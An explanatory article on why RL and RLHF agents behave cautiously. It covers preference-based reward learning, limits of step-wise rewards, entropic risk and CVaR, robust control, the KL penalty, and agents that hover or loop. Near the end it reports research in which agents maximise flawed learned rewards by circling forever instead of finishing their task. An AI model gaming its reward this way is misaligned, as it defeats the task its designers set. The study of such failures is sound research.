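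The researchers call this ranking risk-averse, and it does penalise spread, but the spread comes from a conflict between two criteria rather than from uncertainty about what will happen. The researchers, not the raters, introduced the aversion by choosing the first percentile. They tested which answers the reward model preferred but did not train a chatbot with it.

### What a reward on single steps cannot express

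Even a designer who knew a user's attitude to risk exactly might be unable to write it as a reward. In most simulated robot tasks, the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent does two jobs, each of which pays 0 or 1, and its user values totals of 0, 1 and 2 at 0, 1 and 1.5 respectively. The second payment is worth 0.5 if the first job paid and 1 if it didn't. The reward for the second job can reflect this difference only if the state records whether the first job paid.

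Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version. If two step-by-step rewards put every possible sequence of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. Exponential utility keeps the order of returns but changes the relative distances between them, so it cannot be the return of any step-by-step reward unless all returns are equal. The same is true of other standard risk-averse utilities, such as the logarithm.

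A return is the sum of each state–action pair's reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the pair occurs. Suppose a sequence uses only two pairs, a good one and a bad one. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, the sequence can split the total weight between them in any proportion by varying when it uses each, because the later steps together weigh at least as much as the first. At 0.4, the first step alone carries 60% of the total weight, so an equal split is impossible.

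Some mixture of the good pair and the bad pair must then tie with a sequence that repeats a third pair of middling value. If that mixture is 70% good, the middling pair lies 70% of the way from bad to good. Two rewards that order all sequences the same way agree on every such tie, so they also agree on all the relative distances. Gambles serve the same purpose in expected utility theory as these mixtures do here.

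The theorem is about spread in the whole return. It still allows a reward that is concave in touchdown speed, because the state at touchdown includes the speed. Aversion to a wide spread in total fuel use, by contrast, requires the state to include something like a fuel gauge. The limit also doesn't apply to a reward model that scores a chatbot's whole answer at once, since the answer is a single step.

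There are exceptions within a single environment. If only one path leads to each state, the state determines the history, so a reward can express any attitude to the return. Skalse and Abate point out that the designer would need to know the environment in detail to write such a reward, and that it would produce different behaviour in other environments. They also show that for any fixed rule that picks one action in each state, some step-by-step reward makes that rule optimal. A reward can therefore make an agent behave as cautiously as anyone likes in its training environment. That is enough for the weak hypothesis, but the strong one requires an attitude to risk that stays the same when the environment changes.

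### Asking about gambles directly

In a one-page conference abstract, *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) call an agent risk-aligned if it acts on its user's attitude to risk. They tested Christiano and colleagues' agent in simple grid worlds and found two shortcomings. The preference data "may not contain risk information" because of the form of the queries, and the learning algorithm has no explicit notion of risk. The abstract gives no measurements, but the warehouse robot example shows that even unlimited preference data can lack risk information.

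The first problem is more basic. If the differences between the fitted scores were correct, an agent that maximised the average score would take the gambles its user wanted, as long as the user followed expected utility theory and the reward could score the relevant outcomes. The algorithm would still need a separate way to handle risk for users like the second coffee drinker, who cares about a guaranteed minimum, or for attitudes to a total that the state does not record.

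A query could supply the distances by asking raters to choose, before anyone knows the result, between the slow route and a corner with a stated chance p of an accident. A rater who is indifferent at p implicitly treats the accident as (1 − p)/p times as bad as the time saving is good. Indifference at 1 in 1,001 gives a ratio of 1,000, and at 1 in 5,001 a ratio of 5,000. Two raters with these ratios would label every pair of finished clips identically, so only their answers to the new query could reveal the difference.

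People often choose cautiously when they face such a gamble themselves. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues had people build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned a sure 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most participants chose the stable tower (84% online and 75% in the laboratory).

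In a second task, people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. Most people stopped even when the light turned red only 5% of the time, although speeding up was then better on average. Kwon and colleagues fitted a model from behavioural economics to these choices, and it suggested that the drivers overestimated the chance of a red light. Some of their caution may therefore have come from misjudging that chance. The bias had limits, as people chose the better option in 93% of trials when it was far better on average.

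Comparisons of finished towers would also favour the stable one, but for a different reason. The unstable tower earns more than 20 points only 20% of the time, so a reward based on the action alone would score it about 1.4 lower than the stable one (ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4), even if every rater were risk-neutral. The agent would match the participants' choices without having learned anything about their attitude to risk. It would fail to match them if the unstable tower usually stood but occasionally injured someone.

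### Judging decisions instead of results

Raters may sometimes judge the decisions in a clip rather than the results. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because only the second includes a penalty for touching the wall. Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second, because the driver made better decisions.

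Their alternative to the summed reward is regret, which measures how much each action falls short of the best one available:

regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent plays as well as possible. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then plays as well as possible. The regret of a clip is the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over its steps, and the model predicts that people tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

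Because regret uses expected returns, choices based on it carry information about odds. In the example with the prize, taking the risk is the better decision if the prize is 11, so a rater who judges by regret prefers a clip of the risk to a clip of safe play, even if the agent lost. If the prize is 9, she prefers the clip of safe play, even if the agent that took the risk won. In the warehouse, she would reject every clip of the fast corner, including the 99% that ended well. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one, which choices based on summed reward do not always do. The proof assumes that raters can recognise the best decision, and in the warehouse that requires knowing that the fast corner ends badly 1% of the time.

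To see which model describes people better, the researchers collected 1,812 choices from 50 people who had learned the rules of a simple delivery game. They measured each model's average cross-entropy loss on these choices, where guessing gives 0.69 and lower is better. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, so regret fit better, though both were far from perfect. The result shows that people take into account where a clip is heading. Because the game involved no chance, the result doesn't show whether they would approve of a good gamble that failed.

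### What raters believe about the agent

Regret assumes that the agent will act perfectly from then on, but raters may expect it to make mistakes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination along the edge of a cliff or by a longer path inland. The edge is better if the car drives perfectly, but a rater who thinks it might slip should choose the longer path. If a rater wrongly assumes perfect driving, the trained car may go over the edge.

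Such a rater need not dislike risk. Suppose the edge saves time worth 10 points and a fall loses 1,000. If she is risk-neutral and puts the chance of a fall at 5%, the expected loss is 50 points and she should choose the inland path. If she puts it at 0.1%, the expected loss is 1 point and she should choose the edge. Her choice depends on how well she thinks the car drives. A reward fitted to her choice of the inland path would presumably score the edge itself as bad and keep the car inland even after it became a better driver.

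Dandekar and colleagues simulated the effect of such mistakes in a small grid world with cliffs. The agent took a random action some fraction of the time, and a simulated rater chose between paths based on what she believed that fraction to be. An agent that never acted randomly earned an average return of 7.9 when the rater knew this, but only 1.7 when she thought it acted randomly 30% of the time. Underestimating the randomness also lowered the return of an agent that acted randomly half the time, from −7.4 with an accurate rater to −8.5 with one who thought it never acted randomly. But an agent that acted randomly 10% of the time did better when the rater thought it never did (3.1) than when she knew the true rate (1.5).

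They also tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove legally in both videos, but it drove faster in one and left more room for error in the other. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. After attention checks, each group had 46 people.

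Participants who had seen the crash chose the safer driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have made the more cautious choices. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. This is modest evidence that people want defensive driving partly because they doubt the car's competence. Studies of learned caution could check for this by asking raters how competent they think the agent is.

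### How the question changes the answer

In its experiment, Rapidata told raters what to value by asking for slow landings. Researchers can also influence raters without changing what they value, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues show in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught all participants the same scoring rules for a delivery game, then tried to make them judge clips by either summed reward or regret.

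Showing people the summed reward or regret of each clip shifted their choices towards that measure, and so did training them to calculate it (p < 0.01 in every case). When people then played a new game with different rules, those trained on summed reward still used it more than untrained people did, but training on regret had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect that the calculation tired people out. Untrained people's choices were also already closer to regret than to summed reward.

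Rewording the question had weaker effects. In groups of nine, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices towards summed reward (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but the shift was not statistically significant.

In one version of the game, the van could enter a tunnel and come out of another at random, which was a good bet far from the goal and a bad one close to it. With ten people per group, the question about decision-making again made no significant difference. A third question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, including the effect of luck. Instead, it made them judge the decision more, and their choices moved significantly towards regret. So a designer can't assume that a question will produce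 the kind of judgement it was written for.

The experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that wording and training can affect whether people judge the bet or its result, and only judgements of the bet depend on the odds. The researchers state that they do not model risk aversion, so the experiments don't show that wording makes people more or less averse to risk. They suggest collecting both kinds of judgement, and use a lottery ticket to explain why. Judgements of the result, based on summed reward, show that winning is better than losing, and judgements of the bet, based on regret, show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

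## How do risk-sensitive and robust control theory explain cautious behaviour?

Even a reward that captured every rater's judgement perfectly would not determine how an agent handles risk. Training still has to combine good and bad outcomes into one number, which is the subject of risk-sensitive control. The agent may also have a poor model of what its actions cause, which is the subject of robust control. The two fields developed separately, but some of their central formulas are equivalent, so a risk-averse agent can behave identically to one designed to allow for errors in its model.

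### Entropic risk

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the average return with its certainty equivalent. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's task, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. For an agent with CARA utility in its return X, this gives entropic risk:

CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)]

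Control theorists usually write it for costs, with the signs reversed and θ or γ in place of α.

Howard and Matheson assumed that adding the same amount to every prize in a lottery adds that amount to the lottery's certainty equivalent. Rewards already collected therefore don't affect the agent's next choice, so it can plan backwards from the last step without tracking them. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that no step-by-step reward can express exponential utility in the return, because Howard and Matheson changed the objective, not the reward.

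Doubling every reward score has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling α. A Bradley–Terry fit spreads the scores further apart when raters choose more consistently. A designer who uses the same α with two groups of raters could therefore get a much more risk-averse agent from the more consistent group, even if both groups feel the same about risk.

For small α, entropic risk has a simple approximation. Let μ be the mean of X, σ² its variance and d = X − μ the deviation from the mean. Then

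E[exp(−αX)] = exp(−αμ) E[exp(−αd)]

When αd is small, exp(−αd) is close to 1 − αd + α²d²/2. The average of d is zero and the average of d² is σ², so

E[exp(−αX)] ≈ exp(−αμ) (1 + α²σ²/2)

Taking the logarithm, with ln(1 + z) ≈ z, and dividing by −α gives

CE(X) ≈ μ − (α/2)σ²

When returns are normally distributed, the certainty equivalent is exactly the mean minus α/2 times the variance. Suppose a fast route has a mean return of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, while a slow route has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. Their certainty equivalents are 10 − 8α and 8 − 0.5α, so the agent prefers the slow route once α exceeds about 0.27. At α = 0.1 it values the fast route at 9.2 and the slow route at 7.95, and takes the fast one, but at α = 0.5 the values are 6 and 7.75, and it takes the slow one.

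The approximation is much less accurate for rare disasters. The delivery robot's gap has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, a mean return of 98 and a variance of 3,996. By the approximation, the robot should prefer the detour's sure 90 points once α passes 0.004, but by the exact formula it should switch at about 0.0013. As *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) points out, the exponential objective also penalises higher moments, which measure features such as a long tail of bad outcomes. An experimenter who estimated α from the variance alone would get about three times the correct value here.

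### Risk aversion as distrust of the model

Now imagine a risk-neutral agent that doubts its model p of the possible returns. An imaginary opponent may replace p with any other distribution q, but pays a price for moving away from p. The price is 1/α times the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q‖p) = the average under q of ln(q/p)

The opponent wants the agent's average return plus this price to be as low as possible. The lowest value it can reach is exactly the entropic risk:

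min over q of { E_q[X] + (1/α) KL(q‖p) } = −(1/α) ln E_p[exp(−αX)]

To prove this, let q\* be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each return x by exp(−αx)/Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−αX)] makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing out the relative entropy between q and q\* gives

KL(q‖q\*) = KL(q‖p) + α E_q[X] + ln Z

Dividing by α and rearranging,

E_q[X] + (1/α) KL(q‖p) = −(1/α) ln Z + (1/α) KL(q‖q\*)

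The first term on the right is the entropic risk, which the opponent can't change. The second is zero when q = q\* and positive otherwise, so q\* is the opponent's best choice.

When returns are normally distributed, q\* has the same spread as p but a mean lower by ασ². At the switching point α ≈ 0.27, the opponent lowers the fast route's mean from 10 to 5.73, and adding the penalty of 2.13 gives a total of 7.87. It lowers the slow route's mean from 8 to 7.73, and adding the penalty of 0.13 gives the same total. The wider a route's spread, the smaller the penalty the opponent incurs for making bad returns likely.

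Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, extends the result to sequences of decisions. The opponent may distort the chances of every transition and pays the relative entropy at each step, and the agent's best action in every state is the same as under entropic risk. (One equation in the paper gives the price as γ times the relative entropy, where γ is Osogami's symbol for α, but his own definition of entropic risk implies 1/γ.)

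The idea goes back to *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973), which studied linear systems with random disturbances and an exponential function of a quadratic cost. It showed that the best controllers also solve a game, which can be competitive or cooperative. Peter Whittle later developed this into a general principle. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Moehle, 2021) describes it as a game in which a risk-averse planner plays against "nature", which picks a disturbance that is harmful but still plausible. If the planner is risk-seeking, nature picks a helpful one. With normal disturbances and quadratic costs, the planner can consider a single disturbance instead of the whole distribution, because optimising a quadratic can then replace integrating its exponential (*iRiSC*, 2021).

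Economists arrived at the same mathematics by studying how to make decisions with a model that may be wrong. *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) describes a decision maker who considers alternatives close to the model in relative entropy and prepares for the worst of them. This approach can cap the relative entropy instead of penalising it. If the cap is h and returns are normal with standard deviation σ, the worst-case model can lower the mean by at most σ√(2h). The agent then subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, whereas under a penalty, as in entropic risk, it subtracts a multiple of the variance. A cap and a penalty can therefore produce the same choice in one problem but different choices when the stakes change.

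### The corresponding result for CVaR

CVaR, the average over the worst fraction c of outcomes, also has an equivalent opponent. The opponent pays nothing but cannot multiply the probability of any outcome by more than 1/c:

CVaR(X) = min over w of E_p[wX], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/c and E_p[w] = 1

To minimise the average return, the opponent puts the full weight 1/c on the worst outcomes until their new probabilities add up to one, and zero on the rest. For the delivery robot's gap with c = 10%, the opponent can raise the chance of a collision from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The average return is then 80, the same as for the robust controller that prepared for that collision rate.

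In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow and colleagues (2015) prove that, for a sequence of decisions, CVaR equals the expected cost under the worst modelling errors that fit within a budget for the whole episode. If the opponent choosing these errors uses up the budget on an early transition, none is left for later ones. Osogami's version gives the opponent a new budget at every step. With c = 10% and two steps, the opponent can make a particular run at most 10 times as likely under the single budget, but up to 100 times as likely under Osogami's.

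Applying CVaR anew at each step can make an agent extremely cautious. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) constructed a problem in which such an agent, with c = 10%, takes a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. An observer might conclude that the agent has an absurd reward, but the excess caution comes from compounding a fairly ordinary level of risk aversion.

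Applying CVaR to the whole episode creates a different problem, because the agent may abandon its own plan. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, an agent gets 2 points 90% of the time and otherwise reaches a state where it must choose between a sure 0 and a gamble that gives 1 point 90% of the time and −2 the rest. Before the episode starts, planning to gamble looks better because the worst 10% of all runs would average 0.7 instead of 0. But if the agent reaches that state and applies the same 10% rule to the gamble alone, the worst 10% of outcomes are −2, so it takes the sure 0. Entropic risk never causes such reversals, because applying it step by step gives the same answer as applying it to the whole return.

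### Three robots that act alike

Three delivery robots could all refuse the gap for different reasons. The first has a learned reward that scores a collision at −19,900. The other two keep the original collision score, but one maximises CVaR over the worst 10% of runs and the other assumes the worst plausible collision rate, one in a hundred. All three value the gap at 80 points, so each takes a detour if it is worth more than 80 points and the gap otherwise.

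The three robots will make the same choices as one another, however many detours an experimenter offers. The first robot's caution comes from its reward, the second's from its risk parameter and the third's from its set of possible models. A report that agents trained on human preferences keep their distance from people is equally consistent with all three explanations.

Economists cannot tell from bond prices alone whether an investor is risk-averse or pessimistic. QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?*, a lecture on asset prices, shows that a risk-averse investor with correct beliefs and a risk-neutral investor with suitably pessimistic beliefs can produce the same bond prices. More price data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two, so researchers need other evidence, such as surveys of forecasters' expectations, or a theory that restricts the possible beliefs.

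People's dislike of uncertainty can also be mistaken for habit. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a 200-round game in which the chances of a reward drifted over time. A model with CVaR fitted 40.2% of them better than one based on averages, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. For clearly risk-averse people, estimates from the model without CVaR showed slower learning and a stronger tendency to repeat earlier choices. Simulated players with a CVaR objective also appeared to repeat choices out of habit, although they had no such tendency. They stayed with a familiar option because they were less sure about the alternative.

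Gagne and Dayan's own measure mixes two of the causes. It applies CVaR to people's uncertainty about the reward probabilities, so it captures aversion to unknown odds as well as to known ones. Even when they simulated players from the model itself, the rank correlation between the true and estimated risk levels was only 0.71, so a single player's estimate could be far from the true value.

Some recent algorithms combine learned rewards with CVaR. In *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), the comparisons determine the reward but the designer sets the risk level. An agent trained this way could be cautious even if its raters were indifferent to risk. Ni and Lai also point out that CVaR can multiply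 the effect of a reward error by up to 1/c when the error falls on the worst runs, where c is the fraction of runs that CVaR averages over. If c is 1%, a crash that the learned reward scores 10 points too low could lower the objective as much as an error of 1,000 points would in an ordinary average.

### Observations that would separate them

The three delivery robots differ once the experimenter changes what they know or removes chance altogether:

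| Value the robot assigns to | Larger collision penalty | CVaR over the worst 10% | Worst collision rate up to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap, as first described | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The gap, once data fix the rate at 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 80 | 98 |
| A certain collision | −19,900 | −1,900 | −1,900 |

In a simulator, the experimenter could make the robots choose between a certain collision and a sure loss of 5,000 points. Only the robot with the larger penalty would take the loss. Risk aversion has no effect when both outcomes are certain, so any remaining preference must come from the reward. Varying the known collision rate would not distinguish this robot from the one with the CVaR objective at rates up to one in ten, because each extra collision per thousand runs lowers the gap's value by 20 points for both.

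Data can distinguish risk aversion from distrust only if the agent's set of possible models shrinks as it learns. An agent that always faces Osogami's opponent under the same penalty will be as cautious after a million runs as after ten, and its choices will be indistinguishable from those of an agent with entropic risk. The two descriptions differ only in what they would lead the designer to do, such as collecting more data or choosing a smaller α.

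Entropic risk and CVaR can respond differently when the stakes change. At α = 0.2, the entropic agent with two routes prefers the fast one, which it values at 8.4, to the slow one, which it values at 7.9. If every return doubles, the means become 20 and 16 and the standard deviations 8 and 2. The agent then prefers the slow route, which it values at 15.6, to the fast one, at 13.6. An agent that uses CVaR never reverses its choice in this way, because doubling every return doubles the CVaR of each route. An agent with a fixed limit on relative entropy also keeps its original choice.

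Another approach is to vary the noise while holding the outcomes and their scores fixed. Jacobson's result makes this a clean test in one class of problems. Suppose a craft is a distance x from the centre of its pad. The pilot applies a correction u, a random gust w with variance σ² moves the craft, and the cost is

½u² + ½(x + u + w)²

A risk-neutral pilot corrects half of the distance however gusty it is, because the gusts add the same average cost whatever the pilot does. A pilot who minimises (1/θ) ln E[exp(θ × cost)] corrects a fraction 1/(2 − θσ²) of the distance, where σ² is the variance of the gusts. With θ = 0.5, this pilot corrects half of the distance in still air and two-thirds when σ² = 1. If stronger gusts make a pilot correct more from the same position, the pilot's objective is not risk-neutral.

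The test is less conclusive for most robots. A risk-neutral lander that loses 100 points in a crash should also leave more room in a strong wind, because its cost jumps at a crash instead of rising quadratically. An experimenter would have to work out the best risk-neutral behaviour at each noise level and look for caution beyond that. Any extra caution could still come from distrust, because the pilot who plays Whittle's game makes exactly the same correction as the risk-averse pilot.

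Developers can run an experiment on artificial agents that economists cannot run on investors. They can take the learned reward from one training system and use it to train a new agent in a simulator with known odds, using an algorithm that maximises only the average reward. If the new agent is just as cautious, the caution comes from the reward. They can also train an agent in the original system on a specified reward and check whether it is cautious too. For language models, asking for the probability of each outcome separately from the choice would be a rough equivalent of the economists' surveys, although the probabilities a model states may not be the ones that determine its choices.

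### When the cost becomes infinite

The pilot's formula breaks down when θσ² reaches 1. The reason is clearest for a single disturbance w, normal with mean zero and variance σ², that costs ½w². The exponential objective requires the average of exp(θw²/2). The probability of w falls off like exp(−w²/2σ²), so the average is proportional to the integral of

exp(−½w² (1/σ² − θ))

If θ is below 1/σ², large disturbances become improbable faster than their exponential cost grows. The integral is then finite and the risk-adjusted cost is

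−(1/2θ) ln(1 − θσ²)

With σ² = 1, the ordinary average cost is 0.5. The risk-adjusted cost is 0.69 at θ = 0.5, 1.28 at θ = 0.9 and 2.33 at θ = 0.99. At θ = 1 it is infinite, which Whittle called "neurotic breakdown".

We can also see why by looking at the opponent's choices. Moving the average disturbance from zero to m adds m²/2 to the cost and incurs a relative-entropy penalty of m²/(2θσ²). When θσ² exceeds 1, the added cost is greater than the penalty for every nonzero m, and the opponent's net gain grows without limit as m increases. When θσ² equals 1, the two terms cancel, but the opponent can still raise the cost, net of the penalty, without limit by widening the spread of the disturbance.

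Over many steps, the threshold depends on the whole problem. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) notes that if the risk parameter is too large, every policy has infinite cost, so the objective can no longer distinguish between them. Planning further ahead can also cause this breakdown. In a problem from *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (2012), when risk aversion exceeds a certain level, an optimal control exists only if the time horizon is short enough.

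Caution becomes expensive before that point. Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, a set of lecture slides, compares controllers in a simulated system with several linked parts:

| Risk aversion θ used by the controller | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Risk-adjusted cost at θ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.387 | 0.511 |
| 1.25 | 0.335 | 0.354 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.386 | 0.348 | 0.510 |

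The first increase in θ raises the mean cost by about 5% and cuts the standard deviation by 8%. The second raises the mean by another 15% and cuts the standard deviation by only 2%. For a user whose risk aversion is 1.25, the most cautious controller is no better than the risk-neutral one. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) found a similar pattern for a simulated robot in gusty wind. The exponential controller performed well at low risk aversion, but near breakdown its control effort and deviations from the target became excessive because it treated the gusts as if an adversary chose them.

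Most rewards for simulated robots and language models have a limited range, so their exponential average is always finite. Extreme risk aversion instead makes the agent's valuation depend almost entirely on the worst possible outcome. At α = 0.01, the delivery robot values the gap at about −1,209 points, even though the average return is 98. A seemingly small α can have this effect if the learned reward has a wide range.

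### Is the penalty towards the starting model risk aversion?

The penalty that holds a language model near its starting model is also a price in relative entropy. Let p be the starting model's distribution over answers to a prompt, q the trained model's distribution and r the reward for an answer. Training maximises

E_q[r] − β KL(q‖p)

The formula resembles the opponent's problem, and the same algebra solves it. Let q\* multiply the probability of each answer by exp(r/β)/Z, with Z = E_p[exp(r/β)]. Then

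E_q[r] − β KL(q‖p) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖q\*)

The last term is zero when q = q\* and lowers the total otherwise, so the optimal value is

β ln E_p[exp(r/β)]

This is the certainty equivalent with α = −1/β, and the negative sign makes it optimistic. For large β, it is approximately the starting model's mean reward plus the variance divided by 2β, so higher variance raises the value. Moehle calls this the risk-seeking case, where nature cooperates with the planner. Here the cooperation comes from training, which makes high-reward answers more likely.

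Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer with reward 0 90% of the time and a better answer with reward 2 10% of the time. Its mean reward is 0.2. With β = 1, the optimal value is ln(0.9 + 0.1 × exp(2)) ≈ 0.49, and the trained model gives the better answer about 45% of the time. A risk-averse valuation of the starting model would be below 0.2.

The optimism concerns the model's own choice of answers, which training can change. It does not make the model favour answers with uncertain rewards. If the better answer is advice that earns 4 points half the time and nothing otherwise, its average reward is still 2, and the optimal model still gives it 45% of the time. The penalised objective is neutral between this advice and advice that always earns 2 points, whereas a risk-seeking objective would favour the uncertain advice and a risk-averse one would favour the certain advice.

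Any caution that the penalty adds must therefore come from the starting model, as it did for the delivery robot that had rarely taken the gap before. But the penalty also preserves recklessness. If the starting model recommends a bold option 99% of the time and a safe one earns 2 points more on average, the trained model still recommends the bold option about 93% of the time at β = 1.

There is a reasonable case for calling the penalty robust, though, because it protects against errors in the reward. For any trained model q,

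E_q[r] − β KL(q‖p) = min over f of { E_q[r − f] + β ln E_p[exp(f/β)] }

An opponent now subtracts an amount f from the reward of each answer and incurs a penalty that depends on how common those answers were in the starting model. The penalty is small for deductions from answers that the starting model rarely gave, so the trained model relies less on the scores of unfamiliar answers. This is sensible if the learned reward is less accurate far from the answers that raters compared. But this caution guards against errors in the reward, and it would not make the model prefer a sure payment to a gamble if both answers were equally familiar.

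A system can combine risk aversion with a penalty of this general kind. *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (2025) studies randomised policies, which earlier work had encouraged with an entropy term, in problems with Jacobson's exponential cost. To find out what makes a language model cautious, a developer could repeat the training with the same reward and β but a bolder starting model. If the caution disappears, it came from the starting model. The developer could also replace an uncertain payoff with a sure one that has the same average reward. This would change the behaviour of a risk-averse model, but not of a model held back only by the penalty.

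## Why would a cautious agent hover and never finish?

A lander that hovers above its pad forever never crashes, so comparing crash rates alone would rank it as the safest agent. Rapidata mentions hovering as the result of descending too slowly. Risk aversion can cause hovering, but so can a positive reward for every step the agent stays in the air, or a planner that rejects every move towards the goal. A reward for staying in the air is easy to create by accident, because comparisons of short clips don't determine how much reward an agent gets per step.

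### A constant that comparisons leave open

Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the zero point of a reward, because adding the same constant to every step changes none of the predicted choices. The constant doesn't affect the agent's behavior either if all episodes have the same length. But if the agent can end an episode early, adding a positive constant makes longer episodes more attractive. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If it gains 1 point per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal, even though the predicted choices between equal-length clips stay the same.

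Suppose a lander gets a reward of 0.1 for each step it hovers, and the discount factor is 0.99. Hovering forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Landing at once gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, so the lander hovers. If the designer subtracts 0.2 from the reward at every step, hovering forever is worth −10 and landing at once is worth 4.8, so the lander lands.

Subtracting too much causes a different problem. Suppose the craft needs 50 more steps of careful flying, at 0.1 points each, before it can land for 5 points. It could instead crash immediately for −3 points.

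| Subtracted from every step | Hover forever | Land after 50 steps | Crash at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.0 | −3 | Hover |
| 0.2 | −10 | −1.0 | −3.2 | Land |
| 0.3 | −20 | −5.1 | −3.3 | Crash |

The same comparisons are compatible with an agent that looks timid, sensible or reckless. The agent lands only when the amount subtracted is between about 0.05 and 0.25. All outcomes in this example are certain, so risk aversion doesn't affect the agent's behavior.

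Christiano and colleagues set the constant by shifting their learned rewards to an average of zero, noting that the comparisons left the position of the rewards "underdetermined". An agent then earns a positive reward for every step it spends in a state that scores above average. Early in training, when most clips show crashes, steady hovering would probably score well above average.

The effect can be large. Knox and colleagues found that reward learning based on summed reward failed catastrophically in grid worlds with episodes of varying length unless they corrected for it, with both simulated and human preferences. A chatbot's reward model that gives each whole answer a single score avoids the problem, because every answer receives the constant exactly once.

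### Rewards that people give directly

When people give numerical rewards instead of comparisons, they set the constant themselves, and they tend to set it high. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone looked at records of 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car out of a valley. One person gave equal amounts of reward and punishment, and the other 45 gave more reward. Those 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines in a game.

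This generosity creates what Knox and Stone call positive circuits, loops of behaviour that earn a positive total each time round. Without discounting, an endless positive loop has an infinite return, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step still has a return of about 50.

To test this, Knox and Stone took reward models fitted to 19 of the car trainers and used them to train new agents with various discount factors. Without discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never got out within the 400-step limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of them still did. The researchers watched five of the undiscounted agents, and all five went in circles. With every model, the undiscounted agent also collected more predicted reward than an agent that considered only the next step, so the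 agents were failing at the task because they were good at maximising the reward.

The original trainers had taught agents that considered only the next step, and might have given different rewards to agents that planned ahead. So in a second experiment, 42 people each trained an agent with one of five discount factors in a 30-position grid world. The agents again reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 learned rewards contained a positive loop. Some trainers seem to have adapted, since most of those whose agents had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward. But for half of all the trainers who gave more punishment than reward, the learned reward still contained a positive loop.

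### When raters judge decisions or progress

Comparisons can also produce loops when raters judge clips by regret, meaning how good the decisions in them were. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a standard method treats these judgements as if they reflected summed reward, the fitted score of an action approximates its advantage, which is regret with the sign reversed.

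The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. Exact advantages would work well as a reward, because no path could total more than 0 and only paths made up entirely of best actions would total 0. If delay lowers the return, every loop includes at least one action that isn't the best, so its total is negative.

Fitted advantages, however, have the same undetermined constant as any other reward learned from comparisons. An undiscounted agent never finishes if the constant raises the best loop's total reward above 0, and always finishes, even in tasks where it should carry on, if that total is below 0. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that used the fitted advantages as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, so the error was often harmless.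 In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total predicted which agent would do better.

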